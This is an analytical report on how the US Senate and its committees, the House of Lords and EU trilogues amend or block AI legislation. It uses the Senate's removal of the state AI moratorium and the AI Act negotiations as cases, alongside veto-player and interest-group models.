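# How upper chambers, committees and trilogues shape AI legislation

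## Which bodies these are and how a bill passes through them

Laws on artificial intelligence and data often change after the main elected chamber has voted on them, or in meetings outside that chamber. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits the amendment to Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Two days later the House accepted the Senate's version of the bill by 218 votes to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, and President Trump signed it the next day.

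The US Senate and the UK House of Lords are upper chambers, the second houses of two-house legislatures. US Senate committees are smaller groups of senators that can amend a bill, or take no action on it, before the full Senate debates it. In the European Union, much of the same work happens in trilogues, closed negotiations in which delegations from the European Parliament, the Council (where the governments of the member states vote on laws) and the Commission (the EU's executive) agree on the text of a law. This report calls these bodies "non-majoritarian" because each can change or stop a bill without being a simple majority of a chamber elected by equal population.

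### A stretched term

Political scientists normally reserve the word "non-majoritarian" for bodies such as courts and central banks. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, gave the standard definition of such an institution as a governmental entity that has its own specialised authority and is "neither directly elected by the people, nor directly managed by elected officials". They included independent regulators, specialised courts, standard-setting boards, central banks and the European Commission. Thatcher's *Reversing delegation* (2022) still used much the same list. Politicians create these institutions deliberately. A central bank that ministers cannot direct makes a promise of low inflation easier to believe, an expert regulator has knowledge that a parliament lacks, and either can take the blame for an unpopular decision.

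Hardly anything in a legislature meets that definition. Voters elect senators and the members of the European Parliament who sit in trilogues, and the Council's negotiators represent national governments. The House of Lords partly meets it because its members are unelected, but its authority covers nearly all legislation, and no one created it to solve a problem of credibility or expertise. The European Commission is the only textbook case, and it has no vote on the final law.

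Upper chambers, committees and trilogues mostly control which text the majority votes on, and when. Every one of these bills still needs a majority at the end. The House of Representatives voted for a budget without the moratorium, and both the European Parliament and the Council must approve whatever a trilogue produces. But a majority voting on a finished package chooses between the package and no law, or at least no law yet, and it might have chosen differently if it had voted clause by clause. This is a reason to call the process something other than majoritarian, though the term should not imply that these bodies have as much power as a constitutional court.

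Some of these bodies work for a chamber, while others hold power in their own right. A Senate committee or a trilogue delegation is what Thatcher and Stone Sweet would call an agent. A chamber gave it a job and can overrule it, so the concern is how far it drifts from what the chamber wanted. The Lords and the Senate are not agents, because the constitution gives them the power to disagree with the other house.

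### The European Union

The Parliament and the Council legislate as equals. Both have to approve an identical text, in a procedure of up to three readings, as the European Parliament's *All you need to know about the ordinary legislative procedure* sets out. In outline:

1. The Commission publishes a proposal.
2. The Parliament and the Council each settle a negotiating mandate, the position that binds their negotiators politically.
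3. Delegations from all three institutions meet in trilogues until they have one text.
4. The Parliament and the Council vote on that text.

The trilogue is the third step, though the EU treaties do not mention it. It grew out of informal meetings in the 1990s and is now the normal way to make EU law. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 term. Of the 415 legislative files in that term, 118 needed no trilogue, and the other 297 averaged about three meetings each. The Parliament and the Council adopted 86 per cent of proposals at first reading and the rest at an early second reading. The third reading, with its formal conciliation committee, had fallen out of use years before.

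The rapporteur, the member in charge of the bill, leads the Parliament's team, and the chair or a vice-chair of the responsible committee presides over it. Shadow rapporteurs, who follow the bill for the other political groups, also take part. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the member states. The Commission attends as a broker, though some accounts describe it as partisan and defending its own draft.

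The full Parliament has often decided little before trilogue negotiations begin. Del Monte counts 187 negotiating mandates in that term that came from a committee and 93 that came from the full chamber. A tenth of the members can demand a vote of the full chamber on a committee's decision to negotiate. They did so 20 times and lost every vote. In the other 167 cases, the full chamber first voted after the negotiators had reached a deal, when any amendment would mean reopening talks with the Council. The EU's General Court observed in 2018 that Parliament and the Council mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial change.

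The Council passes a law by qualified majority, which requires the support of 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). A few large countries can therefore stop a bill that most governments support.

Evidence that trilogues let a few negotiators escape their colleagues' control has been hard to find, Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood (2021) conclude in *Black boxes and open secrets*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 86 people in and around the process. Scholars had expected negotiators to manage what their colleagues knew and shut out the smaller parties. Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood attribute the lack of evidence to changes in the Parliament, which has since brought all its political groups into the negotiations and tightened the duty to report back. They are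 much less reassuring about openness to the public, and they concede that very little is known about what happens on the Council's side.

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst compare a trilogue to a conference between the two houses of Congress, but with a third party. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, went through this process.

### The United Kingdom

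A British bill can start in either house. Each house debates its principle at second reading, works through the detail, and votes again at third reading. If the houses disagree, the bill goes back and forth between them (ping-pong) until they agree on one text, which then receives royal assent. The Lords usually acts on a bill after the elected Commons has finished with it. When a bill starts in the Lords, the peers amend it before the Commons considers it, and can consider it again at the end.

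Most peers hold their seats for life, and successive prime ministers have chosen most of them. Up to 26 bishops and archbishops of the Church of England also sit. The UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* removed the last members who sat by inheritance, and their right to sit ended on 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026). No party has a majority. The UK Parliament's *Lords membership* for mid-2026 lists 246 Conservatives, 216 Labour peers and 156 crossbenchers, who belong to no party, out of about 775 members. The Labour government has a large majority in the Commons but fewer peers than the Conservatives. The House of Lords Library's *House of Lords data dashboard* shows that no party or group had a majority in the Lords at any time between 1999 and 2016.

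Until 1911 the Lords could veto almost any bill. The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 replaced the veto with a power to delay. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the Commons has to pass the same bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its second reading in the first session and its third reading in the second. The Lords must also receive the bill at least a month before each session ends. Together, these conditions delay a bill by at least 13 months. Governments have overridden the Lords in this way only seven times. The threat alone may often be enough to make the Lords give way, although the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) says that nobody can work out how often.

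The Lords has less power than usual over a money bill (one that deals with tax or public spending), which it cannot amend and can delay for only a month. It has more power over a bill that started in the Lords, because the Parliament Acts do not apply and the Commons has no legal means of forcing the bill through. The Institute for Government also describes the Salisbury Convention, a custom that peers should not block a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

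### The United States

Both houses of Congress must pass a bill in identical words before it goes to the president. In the Senate, a new bill normally goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. If the chair does, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which its members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Greene (2024), in *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate*, notes that a committee may approve several bills within minutes or spend days on one, and that the rules protect individual members enough that bills move through committee fastest when the parties agree.

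According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the process is rarely predictable and many bills skip the textbook sequence. The AI moratorium was one such case. In June 2025, Democrats on the Commerce Committee were still asking for a markup of the part of the budget that contained it.

After a bill leaves committee, the Senate must agree to take it up, either by passing a motion or by unanimous consent, which one senator can block by objecting, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Senators can then filibuster the bill, meaning they keep debating so that no vote takes place. Ending a filibuster usually takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 of 100, according to the CRS report *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019), so 41 senators can hold up a bill that 59 want. Budget reconciliation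 bills are exempt from this rule, which allowed the 2025 budget to pass the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

Each state elects two senators whatever its population, so Wyoming has as many as California. Republicans held the chamber 53 to 47 before the November 2026 elections (Skinner, Gooding and Frank, *Senate election results*, 2026). Democrats then gained a net four seats, giving them a majority of at least 51 to 49 (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026). The change also affects committees. The parties choose who sits on each one and the majority party supplies the chairs, so in January 2027 a different set of people will decide which AI bills get a markup.

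### Formal powers side by side

| Body | Can it propose a bill? | Amend? | Delay? | Kill? | Does it meet in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | Yes, except money bills | Yes, except money bills | Yes, for 13 months or more | Rarely; chiefly bills that began in the Lords | Yes |
| US Senate | Yes, except tax bills | Yes | Yes, with no time limit | Yes | Yes |
| US Senate committee | Yes | Yes, if the Senate accepts the changes | Yes, by not taking a bill up | In practice, unless the Senate bypasses it | Usually |
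| Trilogue | No; the Commission does | Yes, if the Parliament and the Council approve | Yes, by not reaching a deal | Not formally; further readings remain | No |

Formal powers are a poor guide to how much influence a body has. A trilogue has no formal power to bind anyone, yet most contested EU laws get their final wording in one. The Senate has the strongest powers in the table and exercises many of them by not acting on bills.

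### Three claims

People who defend or attack these bodies tend to make one of three claims. One is that the bodies make law more cautious, meaning that they add or keep duties, limits and bans intended to prevent harm. The best reason to believe this is that each extra body whose consent a bill needs gives someone worried about a risk another chance to demand a safeguard in return for agreement.

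Critics more often say that these bodies give industry more influence over the text. The best reason to think so is that a company can more easily persuade a dozen negotiators or one committee chair out of public view than several hundred members in the open.

The remaining claim is almost the opposite, that such bodies protect large, poorly organised groups, such as consumers or children online. A peer with a seat for life does not need donors or party managers to keep it, and can spend years on a cause that no well-funded lobby has taken up.

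The 99 to 1 vote shows how hard it can be to tell these claims apart. It preserved state limits on AI, which looks like caution. It also went against the companies, since the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The House, which is elected from districts of equal population, had given them what they wanted. Cantwell presented the result as a victory for consumer protection. But the Republicans who broke with their party had mixed reasons, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). They worried about deepfakes and jobs, and also about the rights of state governments. A senator who cared only about states' rights, and not about the dangers of AI, would have cast the same vote.

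## Why an extra stage of approval changes a law, and how to measure the direction

A body that can only accept or reject a bill still affects its content, because the drafters have to write something the body will accept. How much they have to change the bill depends on what that body wants and on what happens if no bill passes. Political scientists usually work this out by placing everyone's preferred policies on a line.

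### A veto on a scale from 0 to 100

Let 0 stand for no rules on AI and 100 for the strictest rules that anyone proposes. Each body has an ideal point, x, which is the strictness it would choose if it could decide alone. It likes a law less the further the law is from that point, in either direction. The fallback, q, is the law that applies if the bodies reach no agreement. A body accepts a proposal, y, over the fallback only if

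|y − x| ≤ |q − x|

The proposal must be at least as close to the body's ideal point as the fallback is. Suppose one body drafts the bill and the other can only say yes or no.

| Fallback | Drafter wants | Other body wants | Other body accepts | Resulting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 to 80 | 60 |
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 to 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 | 50 | 40 to 60 | 40 |

With no existing rule, a second chamber whose ideal is 40 would prefer a milder law than the first chamber's 60. It still accepts the bill unchanged, because 60 is only 20 points from its ideal and having no law, at 0, is 40 points away. A second chamber whose ideal is 20 would rather have no law than 60. The most the first chamber can get it to accept is 40, which is as far from 20 as 0 is. Any second chamber whose ideal is at least 30 accepts 60.

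Suppose a rule of 60 is already in force and a government wants to cut it to 20. A second chamber that prefers 50 accepts nothing below 40, so the government can cut the rule only to 40.

A veto therefore protects the fallback, whether it is lax or strict. Tsebelis (2002) makes the same point about budget deficits in *Veto Players*. He argues that when more bodies have to agree on policy, deficits stay where they were, high in Italy and low in Switzerland or Germany. Some economists had argued that countries with more such bodies run bigger deficits. Tsebelis describes institutions as "like shells" because the results depend on who occupies them.

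The US Senate's power to block legislation can preserve AI regulation or keep it light, depending on the fallback. When the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the fallback was the state laws, which survived. When it fails to pass a federal AI bill, the fallback is no new federal law, so regulation stays light. In the 2026 talks on the EU AI Act, the fallback was strict because new duties were due to apply in August unless the negotiators agreed otherwise.

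A veto alone cannot make a law stricter than its drafter wanted if the rules would be even laxer without that law. For example, if there is no existing law and the first chamber wants a strictness of 60 out of 100, a second chamber that wants 90 has to accept 60. To get a stricter law, the second chamber needs a way to make its own proposal.

### Offers, delays and bad fallbacks

The body that makes the last offer has the advantage. Suppose the first chamber wants 60, the second wants 20, and there is no existing law. If the first chamber makes the final offer, it can get 40. If the second chamber rewrites the bill and the first can only accept or reject it, the law ends up at 20, because the first chamber still prefers 20 to no law. When neither side can make a final offer, as in most trilogues, the negotiation should end somewhere between 20 and 40.

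The House of Lords can also use delay to win concessions on bills it cannot veto. Suppose a government wants 60 on the scale and would give up ten points to avoid the wait. It will accept anything from 50 to 70, so a House of Lords that wants 80 can get 70. This works only if the government is in a hurry and believes the peers will keep insisting.

Whoever makes the final offer has more power when the fallback is bad for the people voting on it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models officials who want to spend as much as possible and must put their spending plan to local voters. If the voters refuse, spending reverts to an amount fixed by law. In Oregon, for example, the amount for a school district depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal proved that when the fallback is below what the middle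 voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget that voters approve and can increase it. Voters approve a large budget because the school would otherwise have hardly any money.

The same happens on the AI scale when a drafter wants 80 and a second chamber wants 40. With no existing law, the second chamber accepts 80. If there is already a law at 20, it accepts no more than 60, and if that law is at 30, it accepts no more than 50. A modest existing law can therefore lead to a weaker new one, because the second chamber loses less by rejecting the bill.

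Sponsors of must-pass bills rely on this kind of threat. They attach an unpopular clause to a bill such as a budget and hope that legislators will accept it to pass the rest. The tactic failed with the AI moratorium because the Senate could vote on that clause separately.

The one-line model leaves out that AI bills usually cover several subjects, that legislators trade one for another, and that nobody knows exactly what the others would accept. Tsebelis notes that a model with more than one dimension rarely predicts a single outcome. The room for change is easier to predict. It shrinks as more bodies have a veto, as their views move further apart and as each becomes more united. When there is little room, who drafts the bill also matters less.

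### What a second chamber adds

Tsebelis and Money (1997) concede in *Implications*, a chapter of their book on two-chamber parliaments, that it may seem trivial to say a second chamber makes the law harder to change. But they distinguish a political side of having two chambers from an efficiency side, as Koenig (2001) explains. The political side is the contest the veto model describes. The efficiency side consists of improvements both chambers would welcome, such as correcting a drafting mistake.

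This predicts that many amendments in an upper chamber will make a law better without making it stricter or laxer. That depends on members having time to read the bill. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023) found that in American state legislatures with more time and resources, one chamber was less likely to simply agree to the other's bills.

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Bicameral Legislature*, started from a different worry, that a small group with strong feelings can pass a law for its own benefit. They imagined 39,601 voters in 199 districts of 199 voters each. To control a single chamber, a group needs a bare majority, 100 voters, in each of 100 districts. So 10,000 people, about a quarter of the electorate, can pass a bill.

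Next they added a second chamber with districts that cut across those of the first, each taking one voter from every original district. The group now needs a quarter of the electorate for each chamber. With random overlap, about a sixteenth of the electorate counts towards both, so the group needs seven-sixteenths in total, or roughly 17,500 voters. A coalition of 10,000 perfectly placed voters could still control both chambers, but Buchanan and Tullock expect it to break up, because each member is so hard to replace that everyone can hold out for a better deal.

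An upper chamber hardly affects a measure that most voters favour equally strongly, since the measure would normally have a majority in both chambers. On this theory, an upper chamber should block favours to narrow groups more often than it blocks laws with broad support. That would help large, poorly organised groups.

The benefit disappears if both chambers represent the same voters in the same way, and it is uneven when their district maps partly coincide. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, American farmers had a built-in coalition across both houses. Brunell and Feld (2012) add that deals between members of different chambers can put a minority back in control. The arithmetic fits the US Senate better than the House of Lords, whose members don't represent districts.

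Testa's *Bicameralism* reviews a model in which lobbies pay legislators for votes. Passing a new law costs a lobby more with two chambers because it has to pay enough in both. By the same reasoning, a lobby that prefers the existing law can stop a new one by winning only one chamber. Testa also describes conditions in which a second chamber makes legislators easier to influence, such as a deep ideological split between the chambers or a shortage of time. Legislators who fear that a bill will run out of time are in a weaker position to refuse a lobby.

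Researchers disagree on whether an extra stage of approval serves the public. *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig, 2023) compared welfare and immigration policy in 14 democracies. Policy followed shifts in public opinion more closely where one chamber dominated. Belgian policy became more responsive after a reform moved power away from the Senate.

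Baker and Gilbert (2025), in *Rational Gridlock*, reach a more favorable conclusion from a mathematical model. If advocates write the proposals, voters do best with two bodies that disagree both with each other and with the typical voter. Some popular reforms fail, but advocates propose milder ones because they must satisfy both bodies. Both results can hold, since policy could follow public opinion slowly and still end up closer to it when it does move.

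### Committees as experts or as advocates

A chamber can normally rewrite what its committee sends it, but chambers sometimes adopt rules against doing so. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, explain these rules as a way to encourage committees to develop expertise. Members will study a hard subject only if their work affects the result. When the full chamber can amend freely, a committee whose views differ slightly from the chamber's has reason to be vague about what it knows. The chamber then distrusts the committee's proposals, and the committee may stop studying the subject. If the chamber can only accept or reject a proposal, the committee gets more of what it wants, and the chamber gets a better-informed law.

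This bargain works only if the committee's views are not too far from the chamber's and expertise is not too hard to acquire. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which two committee members advised a legislature. Their advice improved its decisions even when they were biased, although the legislature learned less when the biases were more extreme. The experiment gave less support to bans on amendment, because when the biases were mild, the legislature gained more from being free to choose any policy than from the extra information a yes-or-no vote would have provided.

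The expertise theory predicts that committees will change AI laws to fit how the technology works. These changes could make a law stricter or laxer.

The rival view is that legislators seek seats on the committees that matter most to their voters and donors, so committees tend to favour the interests they oversee. Krehbiel (1990) tested this using interest groups' ratings of members of the US Congress between 1979 and 1986. With few exceptions, he could not show that committees were more extreme than the whole chamber. A reply co-authored by Grofman (1990) argued that committees should be unrepresentative only under certain conditions, and that votes in the full chamber are the wrong evidence for testing whether they are. This objection is serious because interest groups base their ratings largely on such votes, and a committee can stop a bill before the full chamber votes on it.

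Donations give a more direct clue. When a party loses many seats, some of its members lose their committee places too. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer, 2016) found that industries overseen by those committees then cut their contributions to these members and gave to new committee members from the other party. Leadership attracts money as well. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, more than tripled his fundraising after he became chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025, according to *PAC donations flow to new committee chairs* (Salant, 2025). Industries evidently think access to a committee is worth paying for, but we cannot tell from the donations whether they got better laws.

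### Few against many

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often beat large ones. Suppose a clause costs ten million people £5 each and saves five companies £8 million each. The public loses £50 million and the companies gain £40 million, so the clause does more harm than good. But each company has a reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save £5. Each person would also benefit from other people's campaigning without joining in. By this logic, the political scientist Melnick explains, lawmakers will neglect the many people who breathe the air, because the costs of cleaning it fall on a few companies.

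If that were the whole story, consumer and environmental laws would be rare. Yet the United States had seen what DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, called explosive growth in both during the previous fifteen years. DeLong was reviewing a book edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that the politics of a law depends on how both its benefits and its costs are spread. Wilson's four types might look like this for AI:

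| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for it | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Tax money for AI safety research |
| Few | Few | Interest group politics | AI companies paying record labels for training data |
| Few | Many | Client politics | Exempting AI companies from consumer protection laws |
| Many | Few | Entrepreneurial politics | Duties on chatbot companies to protect children |

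Olson's logic applies best to client politics. In entrepreneurial politics, somebody has to take up the cause of unorganised people, perhaps a campaigner or a politician with a reason to seek attention. An upper chamber could help by giving that person a platform and the right to propose amendments, but a committee chair who controls the timetable could just as easily block them.

Wilson himself thought it much too simple to say that regulated industries dictate their own regulation, and he did not offer another single explanation. DeLong also reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This problem is common with AI, since lawmakers may write a rule for general-purpose models years before anyone can tell which companies will build on them or whom they will harm.

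The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that a group winning a private dispute benefits from keeping it private, while the losing side benefits from drawing in more people. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) lists American studies that fit this pattern, in which businesses were more active where few people were watching and citizen groups played a larger part in open disputes. Industry should therefore do better in a trilogue or an unreported committee negotiation than in a public debate in the Lords. The 99 to 1 vote fits the prediction, though state governments had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium and were better organised than ordinary consumers.

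### Four entries for every change

To test these theories on real laws, each change needs the same four entries:

1. the text before the body acted;
2. the text afterwards;
3. who asked for the change;
4. who bears its cost.

Comparing the text before and after a body handles it shows whether that body made the law more cautious. Correcting a cross-reference counts as neutral. Postponing a duty counts as less cautious while the delay lasts. If a committee never takes up a bill, the law already in force counts as the text afterwards. Otherwise, the comparison would miss the effect of a chair who kills bills by ignoring them.

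A change counts as industry influence only if it moved the text towards what AI developers or users asked for and there is evidence that they caused it. This is separate from whether the change made the law more cautious, since a large company may lobby for a strict rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

The cost entry helps identify changes that protect diffuse interests. If a few chatbot companies pay for safeguards that benefit millions of children, a diffuse interest has gained. If AI companies have to pay record labels, one concentrated interest has gained at the expense of another, even if the labels' supporters describe the result as justice for ordinary musicians.

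Before the Senate acted, the text included an AI moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it on a proposal from Cantwell and Blackburn, leaving AI companies with the cost of continuing to follow different state laws. The change counts as more cautious and as a defeat for the industry. It also benefited people protected by state AI laws, whatever the senators' motives were.

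### The choice of baseline

A campaigner and a company can disagree about whether a law is stricter or laxer and both be right, if they measure from different starting points. Suppose again that there is no existing law, the first chamber passes a bill at 60 and the second chamber cuts it to 40. The result is 40 points stricter than having no law, but 20 points laxer than the first chamber's bill.

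Dür and colleagues use the fallback as their baseline when they measure how well an interest group did. With o as the outcome, their score is

success = |x − q| − |x − o|

so a group scores well if the outcome is much closer to its ideal point than the fallback was. They give the example of one group that wants 20 and another that wants 50, with an outcome of 35. Each is 15 points from what it wanted, which looks like a draw. But if the fallback was 20, the first group already had exactly what it wanted and lost 15 points, while the other gained 15. If the fallback was 50, the scores are reversed. With a fallback of 0 both groups gained, by 5 and 35 points.

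That baseline is right for asking who gained from the whole process, but the effect of a single stage is better measured against the text that would have become law without it. This is usually the text that the stage received, which is why the first entry records it. The fallback should still appear beside it, because a stage can greatly change a bill while leaving the law in force as it was, as the Senate's vote on the moratorium did.

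Even the earlier text can mislead, because the first chamber writes it with the second chamber's response in mind. A first chamber that wants 60 may ask for 80 to leave room for concessions, and a later cut to 60 then looks like a defeat. Or it may propose 40 because it knows that the second chamber will refuse more, as in Baker and Gilbert's model. The second chamber then passes the bill unchanged and appears to have had no effect, although it took 20 points off the law. The final votes cannot reveal this, but earlier drafts and statements by the people who wrote them sometimes can.

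### Success, influence and famous cases

An interest group can get what it wanted without having caused it. In the veto model, a second chamber at 20 cuts a law from 60 to 40 without any lobbying. A company that hoped for 20 would welcome the change and might well credit its own lobbying.

Dür and colleagues accept that they measure success, which may reflect luck rather than influence. They argue that luck alone should not consistently favour one type of group across many laws. This is reasonable for a large sample, though a consistent pattern could also arise because governments happen to agree with a certain type of group. The argument does not help with a single law, where better evidence of influence would be a negotiator who changed position after meeting a company, or wording that first appeared in a lobbying paper. Even copied wording may not show influence, because the legislator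 may have already decided what to do and only needed a draft.

If Schattschneider was right that industry does worst when the public is paying attention, a list of well-known cases will contain too many defeats for industry and too few quiet successes, because journalists and researchers write about the cases that drew attention. Dür and colleagues faced this problem because they mostly chose EU proposals that had received at least some public attention. As a check, they added six proposals chosen without that condition.

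A sample of the best-documented AI cases has the same bias, because the AI Act, the Lords' fight over training data and the 99 to 1 vote all attracted far more attention than an ordinary bill. Counting such cases probably understates what industry obtains from clauses that nobody outside the negotiations contested. It also leaves out bills that supporters never introduced because they expected a committee chair to ignore them.

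## How trilogues work and what they changed in the EU AI Act

The effects of trilogues are easier to trace in the AI Act than in most EU laws, because more of the texts are public. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament had each published a full version by June 2023, when the trilogues began, and a journalist published the negotiators' working document soon after the talks ended. Comparing these texts shows what changed in the closed meetings, but finding out who caused the changes takes other evidence, and there is less of it.

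### From two mandates to one text

The Council settled its negotiating mandate on 6 December 2022, with all the governments in favour, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). In the Parliament, the consumer protection and civil liberties committees handled the bill jointly, so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The full chamber adopted the Parliament's mandate on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Rapporteurs can point to a large majority when they refuse a concession in negotiations.

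The Council's presidency changes every six months, so Sweden opened the negotiations, Spain led them for the rest of 2023, and Belgium handled the final drafting in 2024. A presidency has to consult the other governments before it concedes anything beyond the mandate. Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* describes one such consultation. On 10 July 2023, eight days before a trilogue, Spain asked the other governments whether they could be flexible about fundamental rights impact assessments. The Parliament wanted organisations that use high-risk AI to assess in writing how it might affect people's rights.

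Most of the work takes place in technical meetings, where staff agree on uncontroversial wording and reduce the remaining disputes to choices for politicians to make in political trilogues. Del Monte also describes bilateral talks between the Parliament and the Council, which run alongside both kinds of meeting, and notes that the line between technical and political questions is often blurred. In *Some personal reflections on the EU AI Act* (2024), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, counted 35 technical and 6 political trilogues. The Parliament had already held 43 technical meetings to write its own position. Six political trilogues is about twice the average for a negotiated bill in that parliamentary term.

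Throughout the trilogues, the negotiators work from a table with four columns. Three set out the Commission's proposal and the two mandates, clause by clause, and the negotiators gradually fill the fourth with compromise wording. *Transparency and trilogues* describes this table as the only jointly drafted record of progress. The AI Act's table ran to 892 pages, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, which reported that Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news site Euractiv, had published it.

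The opening paragraph of the Act's preamble is an example of one row of the table. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) prints the three starting versions side by side. The Commission wrote that the law's purpose was to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market, and the Council kept this wording. The Parliament put "human centric and trustworthy" AI first, followed by protection for health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. The final version begins with the internal market and then adds almost everything on the Parliament's list. Negotiators can often settle a preamble by including both sides' words, but this doesn't work for a ban when one side wants exceptions and the other wants none.

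Disputes of that kind were still open when the last political trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December 2023. The talks ended late on Friday and lasted 37 hours, according to Breton (2023) in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. Bertuzzi, who had covered them, told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that some of his sources were too exhausted to remember details they had discussed twelve hours earlier. The negotiators were in a hurry because of the European elections in June 2024. According to Roccia, in *White smoke on AI omnibus, but are lessons really learned*, the Commission had set itself a hard deadline to get the law agreed before the elections.

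The negotiators announced a provisional agreement that night, although they had not yet agreed on the text of some articles. Zenner had said in IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* that they might settle the main political points and leave the details to technical talks. Staff kept drafting until 19 January 2024. Bertuzzi warned at the time that this drafting could also change political points, since the wording of an exception often determines how much it permits.

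A provisional deal then goes to the responsible committee for a single vote, before the final votes in the Parliament and the Council, which seldom change it. Del Monte reports two explanations from earlier research. The negotiators usually start with a strong mandate, and a Parliament that broke a deal would find the Council harder to bargain with next time. The Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council endorsed it in May, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* timeline. The Parliament's majority was slightly larger than for its own, stricter version nine months earlier. Some members may have preferred the compromise, but by then the only alternative was no AI Act before the elections.

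### Five rules in four versions

The Commission's April 2021 proposal treated AI much like any other product. Its main procedure was a check that a system meets the rules before it goes on sale, which *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces to EU product safety law. The proposal banned a few uses and placed most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. The Council narrowed the definition of AI and loosened the rules for police forces. The Parliament added bans and duties but also exempted some systems that the Commission would have covered.

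| Dispute | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | Some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems, with details for the Commission to settle later | Binding duties for every foundation model | Basic duties for most models, heavier ones for those with "systemic risk" |
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Complete ban | Ban with narrower exceptions than the Commission's |
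| Exemption filter for high-risk systems | None | Exempts "purely accessory" systems | Exempts systems that pose no significant risk, after notice to an authority | Exempts four kinds of minor task, on the provider's own assessment |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | None | Required of nearly all organisations using high-risk systems | Required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
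| National security | Exempts only military systems | Exempts military, defence and national security uses | Exempts only military systems | Exempts military, defence and national security uses |

### The foundation model dispute

A foundation model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Commission's draft had no rules for such models because it regulated AI by intended use. Under that approach, a company selling a program that ranks job applicants must meet the high-risk requirements, but the developer of the language model inside it does not.

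France, which held the Council's presidency in early 2022, proposed to cover "general purpose AI systems". *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the proposed definition, which lists functions such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. The Council adopted its mandate six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It included these systems, but asked the Commission to work out later how the high-risk duties should apply to them.

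The Parliament went further by separating foundation models from the systems built on them and making the models' developers responsible for reducing foreseeable risks, checking their training data and documenting their work. The reasoning is that a small firm building a hiring tool cannot inspect or repair a model that another company trained. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that researchers at Stanford University played a big part in developing this idea.

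By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The talks broke down on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) called this a U-turn that could endanger the whole Act. All three governments had supported the Council's mandate a year earlier.

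They set out their alternative in a joint paper that reached the press around 19 November. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported. No penalties would apply at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). TechInformed quotes the governments' argument that the risks lie in how people apply AI, "not the technology as such".

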